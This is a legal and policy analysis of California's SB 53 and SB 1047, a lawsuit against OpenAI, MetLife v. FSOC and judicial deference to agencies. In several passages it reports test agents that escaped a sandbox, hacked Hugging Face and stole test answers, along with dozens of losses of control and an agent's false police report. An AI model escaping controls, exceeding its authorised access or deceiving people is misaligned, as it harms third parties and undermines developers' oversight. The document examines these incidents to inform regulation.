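As KQED notes, California already requires companies that suffer a data breach to disclose it. Hugging Face, the victim, could therefore have had a legal duty to tell people if the intruders had taken certain personal data, while OpenAI, whose models carried out the intrusion, arguably had no duty under SB 53 to tell even the state. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so if the intrusion had happened in either state after its law took effect, the reporting deadline would have been shorter but the intrusion would have been no more reportable.

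### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. In July he told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law. In September he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

The final text of SB 1047 largely supports him on reporting. It would have required developers to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident", defined as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways. These included a model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. OpenAI's staff had asked the models to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face, and the sandbox was a technical control that failed.

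| | SB 53, deception clause | SB 1047, as vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Must the model deceive its developer? | Yes | No |
| Does a test exclude the event? | Yes, if the developer designed it to elicit the deception | The definition has no such exclusion |
| What increase in risk is needed? | The event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The event demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm |
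| How much damage defines the underlying catastrophe? | More than $1 billion | At least $500 million |
| When is the report due? | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning of the incident or of facts supporting a reasonable belief in it |
| Who receives it? | Cal OES | The attorney general |

SB 1047 would have removed two of the three obstacles and lowered the third. OpenAI could still have argued that a theft of test answers did not demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. "Increases" might even have been harder for the state to prove than SB 53's "demonstrates", because it may require the event itself to add to the danger. A sandbox failure does so more obviously than a deceptive message, since it gives dangerous models access to the internet. Wiener is probably right, but a court could have disagreed with him.

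Some supporters of SB 1047 think it could have prevented the intrusion. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that the bill would have made companies take more measures against loss of control, and that California could have begun to set up mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have moved state AI policy forward by about two years.

This is harder to establish from the bill's text. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely, but that ability is of little use to a company that does not know its agents have escaped. The bill's ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm did not apply to use exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI would have said that it was conducting such an evaluation,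 and the state would have replied that testing unfiltered hacking models in a weak sandbox was not reasonable. The yearly audits might have exposed the weak sandbox beforehand if an auditor had examined it.

Newsom's office did not accept that his veto of SB 1047 had been a mistake. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 addressed frontier AI and "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight California members of Congress who had urged the veto, said they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna prefers federal regulation.

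### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The caption of his complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act to end a public nuisance (an interference with rights that a whole community shares). The allegation that OpenAI deceived the public falls under the Unfair Competition Law as a fraudulent practice.

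SB 53 is not in the caption, but a breach of it could still support the claim that OpenAI's practices were unlawful. The act could also support a claim that the practices were "unfair," even if OpenAI never violated it. Some California courts require such a claim to rest on a policy that legislators have already declared, and SB 53's findings on catastrophic risk could supply one.

The remedies nevertheless suggest that SB 53 is not the main basis of the case. Xinhua lists a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. It does not mention SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

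The state's choice of the Unfair Competition Law over SB 53 could lead to a smaller penalty or a much larger one, depending on how the court counts violations. If the court found one violation by each defendant for each of 80 admitted losses of control, the total would be $400,000. Courts can also count individual communications, as the trial judge did in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), where a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic implants. If the state proved that OpenAI had misled the public about its safeguards, and the court counted each misleading communication as a violation, the total could far exceed any likely penalty under SB 53.

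The court orders matter more than the penalties. SB 53 provides for penalties but gives the attorney general no express power to make a company test its models differently. Under the older laws, a judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests better, monitor them continuously, or stop testing until it had made those changes.

The older laws also let the state avoid the definition of catastrophic risk. To win on deception, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's statements about monitoring and secure testing were likely to mislead the public. He does not have to connect those statements to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the good-faith exception in SB 53 does not apply. The state could start with the fact that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27.

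Public nuisance is the more ambitious claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and required them to pay to remove it from older houses. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". But the lead paint was already in people's homes, while much of the harm in the OpenAI case is possible future harm, and courts generally require more than a fear of future injury before they restrain conduct. The two sides' experts may therefore argue about the probability of a disaster, but without a casualty figure set by statute.

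The state's complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Their warning helps explain why the problem is urgent, but the state does not have to prove that the risk they described meets SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk".

OpenAI could argue in its defence that legislators decided in SB 53 which incidents a developer must disclose and left this one out. The California Supreme Court's decision in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) makes that argument difficult. Under that decision, plaintiffs may not use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that another law clearly permits, but a law does not permit conduct merely by failing to prohibit it. SB 53 does not permit developers to lose control of their models or to mislead people about it.

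### OpenAI's answer and the other legal actions

OpenAI's public response concentrates on what it has done since July. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. He said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions. OpenAI's report of 26 August promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. It also said that the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning data belonging to OpenAI's own customers, given the five datasets involved at Hugging Face.

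These measures could persuade a judge that an order is unnecessary, but they do not rebut the claim that earlier statements were false. They may also help the state a little, because if a few months were enough to build better isolation and monitoring, Bonta can ask why OpenAI did not do so before running the test.

Pusateri also argues that the state has singled out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and this argument has some factual support. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofit groups filed their own suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents besides the Hugging Face intrusion, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police.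 But a defendant does not escape liability because others did something similar, and Bonta can sue the other companies later.

The nonprofits' case could also raise the question of whether private groups can enforce SB 53 indirectly. Only the attorney general can sue for the act's penalties, but in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) the California Supreme Court let private plaintiffs base an unfair-competition claim on a federal law they could not enforce directly. If courts extended that reasoning to SB 53, private groups could seek court orders against developers that break the act, although they could not collect its penalties. They would first have to show that they had lost money or property, which is a serious obstacle for organisations the agents did not attack.

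Officials elsewhere have also turned to general laws. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that the company may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. The coalition told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. Pennsylvania has no frontier AI law like California's, but its attorney general could still make these demands.

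### A failed definition or a high bar?

There is good evidence that legislators meant to set a high bar. They knew, as Bauer-Kahan said, that no company met the thresholds when the act passed, and they had narrowed the deception clause while drafting it. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with the governor on a bill "that he would sign". If legislators deliberately excluded smaller incidents, Cal OES did not misapply the law by excluding an intrusion into five datasets. A high bar also spares a small agency from reviewing every strange laboratory result, and gives companies less reason to avoid testing their models rigorously.

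That defence works well for the three kinds of incident that require harm, but less well for the deception clause, which would have no purpose if legislators had wanted reports only of injuries and disasters. The clause covers one kind of warning that comes before the damage. The Hugging Face intrusion was such a warning, and given the August findings, it may have satisfied the clause. In its short answer, Cal OES treated a close legal question as if it were easy.

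The definition's high threshold is also hard to justify because meeting it leads only to a confidential report, which according to Arnold and Llerena need contain little more than the date and a brief summary. A threshold that high would make sense if meeting it exposed a company to a shutdown or a ruinous fine. Filing an unnecessary report takes a few hours of a lawyer's time, but if a company fails to file a necessary one, the state may hear about a dangerous model only from the victim.

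The definition therefore worked roughly as its drafters intended, but it did little to further the act's stated aim of alerting policymakers to serious risks. California learned of this incident because Hugging Face noticed an intruder and OpenAI chose to identify it. Several of the state's later proposals respond to that gap, as does OpenAI's request for a stricter law. Until legislators act on them, an AI company can lose control of its models dozens of times without clearly having to file an incident report with Cal OES, as long as nobody is hurt.

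## MetLife v. FSOC as a test of systemic-risk findings

No court has yet reviewed an official finding that a particular AI model poses a systemic or catastrophic risk. The nearest American precedent comes from finance. In 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of federal regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, decided that financial trouble at the insurer MetLife could endanger the US economy. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge overturned the decision.

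### How FSOC designates a company

Congress created FSOC in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after trouble at firms other than banks had spread through the financial system. Section 113 lets FSOC "designate" a nonbank firm, which places it under the supervision of the Federal Reserve. At least 85 per cent of the firm's revenue must come from financial activities, or at least 85 per cent of its assets must relate to them.

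The section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets FSOC designate a company under either of two standards. The first is met if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. The second is met if the company's activities could pose the same threat because of features such as their size, their mix or their links to the rest of the financial system. Both standards use "could" without specifying how probable the threat must be.

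A designation needs the votes of at least two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, who is the Treasury Secretary. With ten voting members, that means at least seven votes, and the other nine members cannot designate a company if the Secretary votes no.

Before voting, FSOC must consider ten factors. Several concern the company's finances, including its leverage (how much it has borrowed relative to what it owns), off-balance-sheet exposures, assets, and liabilities, including any reliance on short-term funding. Others concern its place in the economy, such as its dealings with other large financial firms and its importance as a source of credit, both in general and for low-income and minority communities. FSOC must also consider the size and mix of the company's activities, whether it owns assets or manages them for others, and how closely other agencies already regulate it.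 A final clause, which later decided part of the MetLife case, adds any other "risk-related factors" that FSOC deems appropriate.

After FSOC designates a company, the Federal Reserve must set stricter rules for it on capital, borrowing, liquidity, risk management and the concentration of its risks. The company must also plan for its own orderly failure. FSOC must review each designation every year.

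Congress left "threat to the financial stability of the United States" undefined. FSOC defined it in guidance attached to its *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2012). Under the guidance, a threat existed if damage to financial markets or lending would be "sufficiently severe to inflict significant damage on the broader economy". The guidance described three ways the damage could spread: firms that had lent to or invested in the company could lose money (exposure), the company could sell off assets and push down prices (asset liquidation), or it could stop providing a service that others needed.

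FSOC also sorted the statutory factors into six categories. Three of them (size, interconnectedness and how easily others could replace the company) measured how far a company's distress would spread. The other three measured how vulnerable the company was to distress: leverage, existing regulation, and "liquidity risk and maturity mismatch", the danger that a company has to repay its debts before it can turn its investments into cash.

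### The designation of MetLife

FSOC told MetLife in July 2013 that the company was under review. Over the next year, FSOC staff met with MetLife 12 times, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages of material. On 18 December 2014, FSOC voted 9–1 to designate the company and gave an explanation about 300 pages long.

FSOC relied only on the first standard, distress. It concluded that MetLife's creditors and business partners could suffer significant losses, that a rapid sale of the company's assets could disrupt markets, and that existing regulators could not prevent either outcome. It added that the company's complexity would make it hard to wind up. The Federal Reserve had not yet written the special rules MetLife would have to follow.

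MetLife sued in January 2015. According to Courthouse News, the company accused FSOC of "unsupported guesswork" and "vague standards", and of applying tests meant for banks to an insurer. It also argued that it was ineligible for designation, that FSOC had ignored its own guidance, and that FSOC should have weighed the billions of dollars the new regulation would cost.

Under section 113, a judge may ask only whether a designation was "arbitrary and capricious". This means checking whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a rational explanation, even if the judge would have made a different decision. The judge can then dismiss the company's case or rescind the designation.

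### Why the judge rescinded it

In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer found that FSOC had twice departed from its guidance without admitting it and had wrongly refused to consider cost.

FSOC's first departure from its guidance concerned vulnerability. Under the guidance, three of the six categories assessed how vulnerable a company was to distress. In the MetLife decision, FSOC said that all six assessed the effects of distress, and it did not evaluate how likely distress was. Its lawyers tried to separate "vulnerability" from "likelihood", but Collyer pointed out that the guidance itself described highly leveraged companies as "more likely to be more vulnerable".

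Under *FCC v. Fox Television* (2009), an agency may change its policy if it shows that it knows it is doing so and gives good reasons. FSOC could not use that rule because it denied that anything had changed. Its lawyer told the court, "Our position has been consistent all the way along".

The second departure concerned the size of the losses. FSOC had promised to look for significant damage to the broader economy, but in Collyer's view it added up other firms' exposure to MetLife and assumed that such damage would follow. Collyer wrote that "predictive judgment must be based on reasoned predictions". FSOC noted, for example, that investors held $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife-backed security and "could sustain losses", but it did not estimate how much they would lose, which institutions would have to sell assets as a result, or how those sales would destabilise a market.

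FSOC also declined to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, the assets that a creditor can take if a borrower does not pay. If a bank lends an insurer $10 billion against $9 billion of collateral, its gross exposure is $10 billion, but it can lose at most $1 billion if the collateral holds its value. FSOC replied that creditors who sold the collateral would drive down prices and hurt other firms. This concern is reasonable, but it belongs to the asset-liquidation channel, and FSOC did not estimate the damage there either.

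Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) in her analysis of cost. There the Supreme Court rejected a rule on power plants because the Environmental Protection Agency had treated an estimated $9.6 billion a year in costs as irrelevant to whether regulation was "appropriate and necessary". Collyer noted that section 113 also uses the word "appropriate", in its clause on other risk-related factors. She concluded that cost was related to risk because expensive rules could weaken MetLife and make distress more likely. FSOC had not answered that argument.

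FSOC objected that nobody could know the cost until the Federal Reserve had written its rules. Collyer rejected this because, when FSOC designated MetLife, it had said that the law did not require it to weigh costs at all, not that it would weigh them later.

### What the judge rejected or left undecided

Collyer rejected MetLife's claim that it was not eligible for designation. The company had argued that its foreign business, which made up more than 30 per cent of its assets and 25 per cent of its revenue, did not count as financial under the statute, which would have put MetLife below the 85 per cent threshold. FSOC called the argument disingenuous, since MetLife had told the Federal Reserve in 2000 that the vast majority of its subsidiaries were financial. Collyer held that MetLife had raised some of its points too late and that they failed in any case.

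Collyer said she had no need to reach MetLife's other arguments, which included constitutional objections to FSOC's structure and procedure. The court's order, the *MetLife Ruling* (2016), therefore did not reject those arguments on the merits when it denied MetLife's motion "in all other respects".

The judge wrote that the statutory phrase about a threat to financial stability was "open to numerous interpretations", but she did not hold that the standard was too vague. She used the interpretation in FSOC's own guidance to judge its work. The ruling therefore gives little support to a company that wants a court to strike down "systemic risk" as meaningless. A regulator can define such a term clearly enough for a judge to apply, but it must then follow its own definition.

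FSOC could have fixed two of the three faults and voted again. It needed either to do the analysis it had promised in its guidance or to explain why it no longer thought that analysis useful. Collyer went further on cost, reading into section 113 a duty that Congress had not spelled out.

### After the ruling

Treasury Secretary Jack Lew strongly disagreed with the decision, and the government planned to appeal (Lambert, 2016, *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*, Reuters). FSOC appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, under the Trump administration, before the appeals court ruled. Collyer's opinion therefore binds no other court, although judges can still find it persuasive.

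Hughes Hubbard's *Risk Is in the Eye of the Beholder* lists American International Group (AIG), Prudential Financial and General Electric as the three companies besides MetLife that FSOC designated under section 113. General Electric's designation applied to its finance arm. FSOC released all three companies, starting with General Electric's finance arm in June 2016, after it had shed more than half its assets and cut its short-term borrowing. It released AIG in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018. General Electric shrank its finance business partly to escape designation, which shows that designation could change what a company did.

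Since then, the main challenges to FSOC's guidance have come from FSOC itself, which rewrote it in 2019 and 2023 and proposed a third rewrite in March 2026.

| FSOC's guidance | Damage that counts as a threat | Weigh costs and benefits? | Assess the likelihood of distress? | Try regulating the activity first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | "Significant damage" to the economy | No | Yes, as Collyer read it | No |
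| 2019 | "Severe damage" to the economy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy | No | No | No |
| 2026 proposal | "Severe damage" to the economy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2019 version, *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, adopted Collyer's criticisms as FSOC policy and went beyond them. FSOC would first ask existing regulators to deal with a risky activity wherever it occurred, and would consider designating a single company only if that failed. Earlier that year, FSOC had promised not to change the guidance without asking for public comment.

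Under the Biden administration, FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) removed the three steps, which it called "inappropriate prerequisites". FSOC argued that Congress had not required any of them and that waiting for other regulators would delay a response to a danger. This time it acknowledged changing its policy and gave reasons, as *Fox* requires. FSOC did not go on to use its designation power, which the guidance was meant to make easier to use.

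FSOC did not change the guidance in 2025. On 25 March 2026 it voted unanimously for a proposal that would largely restore the 2019 version, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), FSOC would also consider whether regulation is holding back economic growth, and would give a company a chance to fix a problem, generally within 180 days, before designating it. Trade groups including the investment advisers' association IAA support the proposal and want designation to be "a tool of last resort".

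FSOC was still working to finalise the new guidance in July, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) records votes on the budget and the minutes at the September meeting but none on the guidance, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force.

Section 113 has hardly changed, but its practical force has depended on who controlled the Treasury and how willing they were to use it. The designation power fell out of use without a judge having to weaken the "threat to financial stability" standard.

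### Did the judge demand an impossible forecast?

Legal academics took both sides. The *Brief of Professors of Law and Finance as Amici Curiae Supporting Defendant* (Andrias, Barr and colleagues, 2015) backed FSOC before the ruling, and the *Academic Experts in Financial Regulation Amicus Brief* (2016) backed MetLife on appeal.

The critics start from the wording of the statute. The first standard concerns what would happen if a company fell into distress, so they argue that FSOC can apply it without estimating how likely that distress is. FSOC argued along these lines when it said that MetLife's approach would set "an unduly high and falsely precise threshold".

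AIG's collapse gives this argument some support. The company still had a double-A credit rating in the summer of 2008, a few months before the government rescued it. An official who first had to show that AIG was likely to fail would probably not have acted. FSOC added in 2023 that if it published a finding that a company was likely to get into trouble, customers and lenders might rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure it feared.

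A cost-benefit test has a related problem. Suppose an insurer's collapse would cost the economy $1 trillion, and designation would cost $1 billion a year and halve the chance of collapse. If that chance is 1 in 500 a year without designation, designation prevents an expected $1 billion of damage a year, which equals its cost. At 1 in 250, it prevents $2 billion and is worth the cost, while at 1 in 1,000 it prevents $500 million and is not. Giant insurers fail so rarely that nobody can tell which of these probabilities is right.

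Even the 2026 proposal acknowledges that financial stability policy is hard to quantify because it depends on rare events. Under the proposal, FSOC would study what could cause a company's distress without trying to show that the distress was "reasonably likely", and it could express costs and benefits as ranges.

Defenders of the ruling reply that Collyer asked FSOC to follow the approach it had announced or explain why it had changed course, and to trace how MetLife's distress would damage the wider economy. They say she did not ask for a forecast of the next crisis. Regulators routinely trace such effects in stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession without predicting one. FSOC could have assumed that MetLife had failed and estimated who would lose money and how much.

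The ruling's defenders are right about vulnerability, because the judge only held FSOC to its own promise to assess it. They are mostly right about losses too, although the judge demanded a lot of FSOC. A regulator can estimate direct losses from contracts and balance sheets, but it can't predict with much confidence how frightened investors will behave, and their reactions may cause the worst damage in a crisis. Courts should accept a range of scenarios for investor behavior.

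The critics have the better argument on cost. In *Michigan*, "appropriate" was part of the test for whether to regulate at all, but in section 113 it describes extra factors that FSOC "deems appropriate", which seems to leave the choice to FSOC. Collyer's sounder, narrower point is that FSOC should have answered MetLife's serious argument that the cost of designation would itself increase the risk.

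### Lessons for laws that classify AI models

The case offers little help to a company that falls into a legal category by crossing a numerical threshold. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its systemic-risk tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so no official has made a prediction that a court could find unreasoned.

The lessons apply when officials use judgement, for instance if the European Commission designates a model below the threshold or orders a provider to withdraw a model. EU courts apply rules similar to the "arbitrary and capricious" test. The Commission must give reasons for its decisions, and its measures must be proportionate, which makes their cost relevant. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission may not depart from its own published guidelines in a particular case without good reasons.

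That rule could matter a great deal for AI. In its guidelines, the Commission tells providers to leave the computing used for safety evaluations out of their totals. If it then counted that computing toward one provider's total to push a model over the threshold, the provider would have a strong objection, even though the guidelines do not bind providers. Collyer reasoned similarly about FSOC's "guidance", writing that an agency has to explain a change whether or not the document is formally binding.

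The judge's criticism of FSOC's figures also has a direct parallel in AI regulation. Suppose the Commission wanted a model off the market and pointed out that 4,000 hospitals used software built on it. That figure measures exposure, like the $30.6 billion in securities. The Commission would still need to say what kind of failure it expected, which hospital services would stop and whether staff could work without the software, but not when the failure would happen.

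American states could face similar review if they give officials more power. An order to shut down a model, which California's agencies recommended in November 2026, would need a finding that the model was dangerous enough, and the developer would challenge it. In New York, the new office in the Department of Financial Services can already make rules. If it published an interpretation of "catastrophic risk" and then abandoned it in one case without explanation, a developer could cite *Matter of Charles A. Field Delivery Service* (1985), in which the state's highest court held that an agency acts arbitrarily when it departs from its precedent without giving a reason.

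Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for insurance. FSOC took 17 months from notifying MetLife to designating it, and the lawsuit took another 15. An AI developer might replace its model several times in that period, so a legislature that wants designation to work for AI will need shorter deadlines, emergency powers or a category that covers a developer's later models. Dodd-Frank lets FSOC act faster in an emergency, but FSOC did not use that power against MetLife.

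### Where the analogy fails

None of the three enacted state laws requires an official to designate a model or a developer, so there is no finding for a judge to rescind. A developer using the MetLife case against SB 53 would have to identify a decision that an agency had failed to explain, and in most cases there won't be one.

Collyer reviewed a decision that FSOC had already made, and she had to defer to it if it was rational. California's attorney general, by contrast, has to persuade a court that a company broke the law, and the judge does not have to defer to his view of the facts. That makes his position harder than FSOC's. But he usually has to prove something much simpler, such as a missing report or a skipped test, and he does not have to show that penalising the company will do more good than harm.

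Under the state laws, developers make the predictions, so in one respect a large developer resembles FSOC more than MetLife. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said that its framework had always meant something narrower than critics thought, much as FSOC insisted that its guidance had never required an estimate of vulnerability. Judge Collyer assessed FSOC's claim by reading the published guidance. A court could read a developer's framework the same way, but it would do so because SB 53 requires the developer to comply with that framework, not because administrative law applies to private firms.

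SB 53's clause on deceptive models comes closest to requiring a prediction like FSOC's. To penalise a developer for not reporting a model's deception, the state has to show that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". A list of the networks an escaped agent could have reached would be open to the same criticism as FSOC's list of exposures. The attorney general's experts would do better to pick one plausible target, such as a payment network, and explain how the agent could have got in, what it could have damaged and why the loss could have exceeded $1 billion.

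## How courts would interpret the terms after Chevron

When a developer and a regulator disagree about what "material" means in "foreseeable and material risk", a court has to decide how much weight to give the regulator's reading. From 1984 to 2024, federal judges often had to accept a federal agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule, but its ruling covers only federal agencies and federal statutes. The country's frontier AI laws are state laws, and state courts have their own rules, so the ruling does not by itself reduce state regulators' influence over terms like "catastrophic risk".

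### From *Chevron* to *Loper Bright*

The old rule came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act required companies in polluted areas to get a permit before building or modifying a major "stationary source" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat a whole factory as one source, so a company could install a new boiler that added pollution without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. An environmental group argued that each boiler was a separate source. The Supreme Court found that Congress had not settled the question and upheld the agency's reading.

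Federal judges applied *Chevron* in two steps, according to the syllabus (the official summary) of the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). They first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question, and if it had, they followed Congress. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any "permissible" reading by the agency, even one they would not have chosen. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), this approach rested on the assumptions that Congress leaves ambiguities for agencies to resolve, that agencies have more expertise than courts, and that agencies are politically accountable for their choices.

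*Loper Bright* concerned a federal rule that required some herring boat operators to pay for onboard observers to monitor the catch. Lower courts upheld the rule under *Chevron*. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, relying on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires a court reviewing a federal agency's action to "decide all relevant questions of law". The majority reasoned that even an ambiguous statute has a best reading, which judges must find. It added that many ambiguities are probably accidental, so they do not show that Congress wanted an agency to resolve them.

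Suppose Congress copied California's definition of catastrophic risk into a federal law. The agency in charge decides that a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of disaster is "material", but a judge thinks the best reading requires a chance closer to 1 in 1,000. The agency would have won under *Chevron* if its reading was reasonable. Under *Loper Bright*, the judge applies their own reading unless the agency persuades them to change it or Congress left it to the agency to decide what is "material".

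### What federal agencies keep

Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), an agency can still try to persuade a court to adopt its reading of a statute. Courts give that reading more weight if it is thorough and well reasoned and if the agency has been consistent. An AI agency that published a technical study and kept the same threshold for five years would deserve more respect than one that announced its threshold during a lawsuit.

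Congress can also give an agency discretion expressly, for instance by writing a statute that covers "material risks, as the agency defines them by regulation". The judge then decides how far the agency's power extends and whether it reasoned sensibly within those limits. In the example above, the judge would have to accept 1 in 100,000 if that was reasonable, even if the judge preferred 1 in 1,000.

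*Loper Bright* did not change the deference that federal judges owe agencies on facts and policy. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court reviewed a federal board's approval of an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The board had written an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court thought the board should have said more about the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges to give "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about which indirect effects to study and in how much detail.

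An older case suggests that such deference could be especially strong for AI. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), which concerned the storage of nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". An estimate of what a new model might help a terrorist do would probably qualify. The agency would still have to explain its estimate, as the court required of FSOC in the MetLife case.

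An agency's interpretation of a statute has less protection when someone sues to enforce the statute. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), a chiropractic practice sued a company over unwanted faxes. During the case, the Federal Communications Commission declared that the federal law on junk faxes did not cover faxes received through online services. Lower courts treated this as binding. The Supreme Court held that a trial judge in an enforcement case must decide independently what the statute means, with appropriate respect for the agency's view, unless Congress has provided otherwise. Under a federal AI law, a developer that had missed the deadline for challenging an agency's published interpretation of "catastrophic risk" could therefore still dispute it when the government sued.

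The major questions doctrine also limits agencies. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to claim a power of vast economic and political significance, and held that the EPA lacked it for a plan to move electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. An AI agency would face the same objection if it relied on a general mandate to "promote safety" to halt the training of all large models. The objection would be much weaker if Congress had expressly authorized the agency to halt the training of a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

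### Why *Loper Bright* does not govern SB 53

*Loper Bright* interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, which applies to federal agencies, so it does not govern how a California judge reads SB 53. The judge follows the California Supreme Court instead. A federal judge would do the same, because federal courts defer to a state's highest court on the meaning of state law. A penalty suit under SB 53 would normally stay in state court anyway. Federal courts can hear many disputes between citizens of different states, but a state does not count as a citizen for that purpose.

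A lawyer who wrongly applied *Loper Bright* to SB 53 might still reach the right answer, because California's rule is similar. The mistake would matter more in New York and Illinois, where courts are more willing to defer to agencies.

### California has no agency that can define the term

California's leading case is *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). The state tax board said Yamaha owed tax on musical instruments it had given away for publicity. The board relied on a short summary of its lawyers' opinions, which it had printed in a tax guide. The California Supreme Court distinguished such interpretations from regulations an agency makes under power delegated by the legislature. A court should consider an agency's interpretation respectfully, and may give it great weight, but must interpret the statute's text for itself. A regulation made under delegated power binds the court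 if it is within that power and reasonably necessary to carry out the statute.

The California Supreme Court reaffirmed this approach in *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Com* (2025). Environmental groups had challenged a decision by the state's utilities regulator to cut what customers earn for power from rooftop solar panels. An appeals court upheld the decision under a 1968 test that accepted any reading with a "reasonable relation" to the statute's purposes and language. The California Supreme Court held that this test no longer applied to most of the regulator's decisions and sent the case back. In March 2026, the appeals court exercised its independent judgment on the statute, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Commission* (2026).

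Attorney General Rob Bonta represented the regulator and argued unsuccessfully for the more deferential test. He would have even less claim to deference in a suit under SB 53, because the judge would be hearing a litigant's argument, not reviewing an expert agency's decision.

Bonta also could not point to a binding regulation, because Cal OES can make rules only to accept equivalent federal reporting standards. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that an earlier draft put the attorney general in charge of incident reports and gave that office a limited power to make updates, but the final act omits that power. No California official can issue a regulation under SB 53 stating that a 1-in-10,000 risk is material.

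Cal OES could publish informal guidance, but California agencies must give public notice and invite comments before they adopt general rules. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court gave no weight to a policy in a labour agency's manual because the agency had skipped this procedure. Agencies can give advice on a single case without it. Under *Yamaha*, such advice carries more weight if senior officials have considered it carefully, if the agency has held the same view for a long time and if the subject is technical. Cal OES's remark that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the reporting threshold would carry little weight, because the agency did not explain which part of the definition the intrusion failed to meet.

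### New York and Illinois give agencies more room

New York's highest court set out its approach in *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual* (1980), a dispute over insurance payments for lost earnings. If interpreting a statute requires knowledge of an industry's practices or an evaluation of factual data, judges accept the agency's reading unless it is irrational or unreasonable. If the question involves only statutory language and legislative intent, they decide it themselves. In *Kurcsics*, the court rejected a regulation by the state's insurance superintendent because it conflicted with the statute. The superintendent's functions now belong to the Department of Financial Services, which houses the new AI office.

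"Foreseeable" is a familiar legal word, and a New York judge would probably interpret it without the office's help. "Material" is harder to classify. Deciding which test results show a material risk of a biological attack requires evaluating technical data, so the office would have a decent claim to deference on that question. Its claim would be weaker if it argued only that legislators had meant "material" to cover very unlikely disasters.

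The office can improve its position by issuing regulations. A valid New York regulation has the force of law, and judges uphold it if it has a rational basis. The office could, for example, list the kinds of test results that make a risk material. It could not replace "more than fifty people" with "more than ten", because the statute sets that number.

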